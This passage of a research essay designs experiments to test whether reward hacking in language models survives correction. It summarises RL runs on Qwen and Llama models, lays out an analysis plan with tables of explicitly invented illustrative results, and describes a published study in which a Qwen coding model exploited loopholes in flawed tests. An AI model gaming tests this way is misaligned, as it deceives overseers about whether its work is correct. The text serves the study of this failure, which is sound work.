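Some models learn to hack much less readily than others. EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using its collection of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 is slow to generalise a tendency to hack from one problem to another. EleutherAI's fine-tuned GPT-OSS models did this more readily.

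The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B is in the same family and hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on the standard problems. How quickly a model learns a hack seems to depend on the combination of model and environment. In *Countdown-Code* too, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after the contaminated fine-tuning.

All arms should therefore start from the same model, not from counterparts in different families. The researcher should also repeat the experiment in a second family before drawing a general conclusion. Wu and Tang's Phi and Llama models would suit this because they learned nearly the same hack.

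### The analysis plan

Before the relearning tests start, the researcher should publish the criterion, the number of seeds, the relearning data and the order of the comparisons. Lyu and colleagues recorded in advance which loophole each of ten later runs would exploit first, and were right in nine. Here the plan could have four steps:

1. Check that the uncorrected hacker hacks in more than half of its answers and that the siblings and corrected models hardly ever do.
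2. Check that the suppressed hacker relearns faster than the corrected sibling.
3. Compare the corrected hacker with the corrected sibling in the supervised test. This is the main result.
4. Compare the corrected hacker with the test-writing sibling, then repeat both comparisons in the reinforcement test.

The researcher should report the savings with a 95% confidence interval as the main result. Savings below 15% could count as negligible if the seed noise floor is smaller than that. The researcher should also report the savings adjusted for honest ability and starting rate, but not in place of the main result.

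The following invented results show how the comparisons work. The figures are median updates to criterion.

| Arm | Supervised test | Reinforcement test |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched sibling | 30 | 95 |
| Corrected sibling | 40 | 140 |
| Test-writing sibling | 34 | 120 |
| Suppressed hacker | 12 | 25 |
| Corrected hacker | 24 | 50 |

In the supervised test, the suppressed hacker saves 70% against the corrected sibling, so the test can detect a hidden hack. The corrected hacker saves 1 − 24/40, or 40%, against the corrected sibling and 1 − 24/34, or 29%, against the test-writing sibling. Practice at writing tests therefore explains some but not all of its speed. In the reinforcement test, the corrected hacker saves 64% against the corrected sibling, perhaps because it also tries the hack more often at the start. If the confidence intervals exclude zero, these results would be evidence that part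 of the hack survived.

Other results would support other conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The suppressed hacker is no faster than the corrected sibling | The test is too weak, so it shows nothing about the corrected hacker |
| All arms reach the criterion within a few updates | The relearning data teach the hack too quickly to reveal a difference |
| The corrected hacker matches the corrected sibling within a narrow margin, and the suppressed hacker is much faster | The correction removed the hack, as far as this test can detect |
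| The corrected hacker is faster than the corrected sibling but matches the test-writing sibling | Practice at writing tests explains the speed, unless that practice taught the control part of the hack |
| The corrected hacker is faster than both in both tests | Something specific to the hack survived |
| The corrected hacker is faster only in the reinforcement test | It tries the hack more often or earns less from honest work, with no sign that it learns faster from examples |
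| The corrected hacker is faster only in the supervised test | A trace survived, but the correction keeps the model from trying the hack, or the reinforcement test had too few seeds |
| The corrected hacker is faster than the corrected sibling but slower than the untouched sibling | A trace survived, but for now the correction still gives more protection than never having hacked |
| The corrected hacker is slower than the corrected sibling and also slower at harmless tasks | Damage may be hiding a trace |

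### The closest published experiment

No published experiment appears to have used this set of arms on a reward hack. The closest is by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. Hacking reached 25% after about 164 steps. At about step 180, when hacking had risen to 40%, they switched a copy of the model to a reward based on complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps.

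Compared with the model's own first run, savings are 1 − 22/164, or 87%. But the corrected model still hacked in 3% of its answers when relearning began, so it could learn from successful hacks immediately. A fairer comparison would count only the steps the first run took to go from 3% to 25% hacking.

Beigi and colleagues also asked the model to judge fixed examples of hacked solutions. They measured how often it did all three of the following: recognised that the solution was wrong, predicted that the flawed tests would accept it, and explained why. This share stayed at about 73% while the complete tests were suppressing the hacking. In a separate branch, where they rewarded answers at random, the share fell back towards 15%, the level of an honest model. The knowledge needed to hack had evidently survived the correction, though a model can understand a loophole without being inclined to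 use it.

The experiment lacks a control model trained on the complete tests from the beginning. This model could train for the same 260 steps before switching to the flawed tests. If it then took 150 steps to reach 25% hacking, savings against it would be 85%, and most of the speed-up would come from having hacked before. If it took 30 steps, savings would be only 27%. Beigi and colleagues could also reopen the loopholes for the model that had received random rewards, to test whether hacking returns more slowly once the model no longer explains how the loopholes work.
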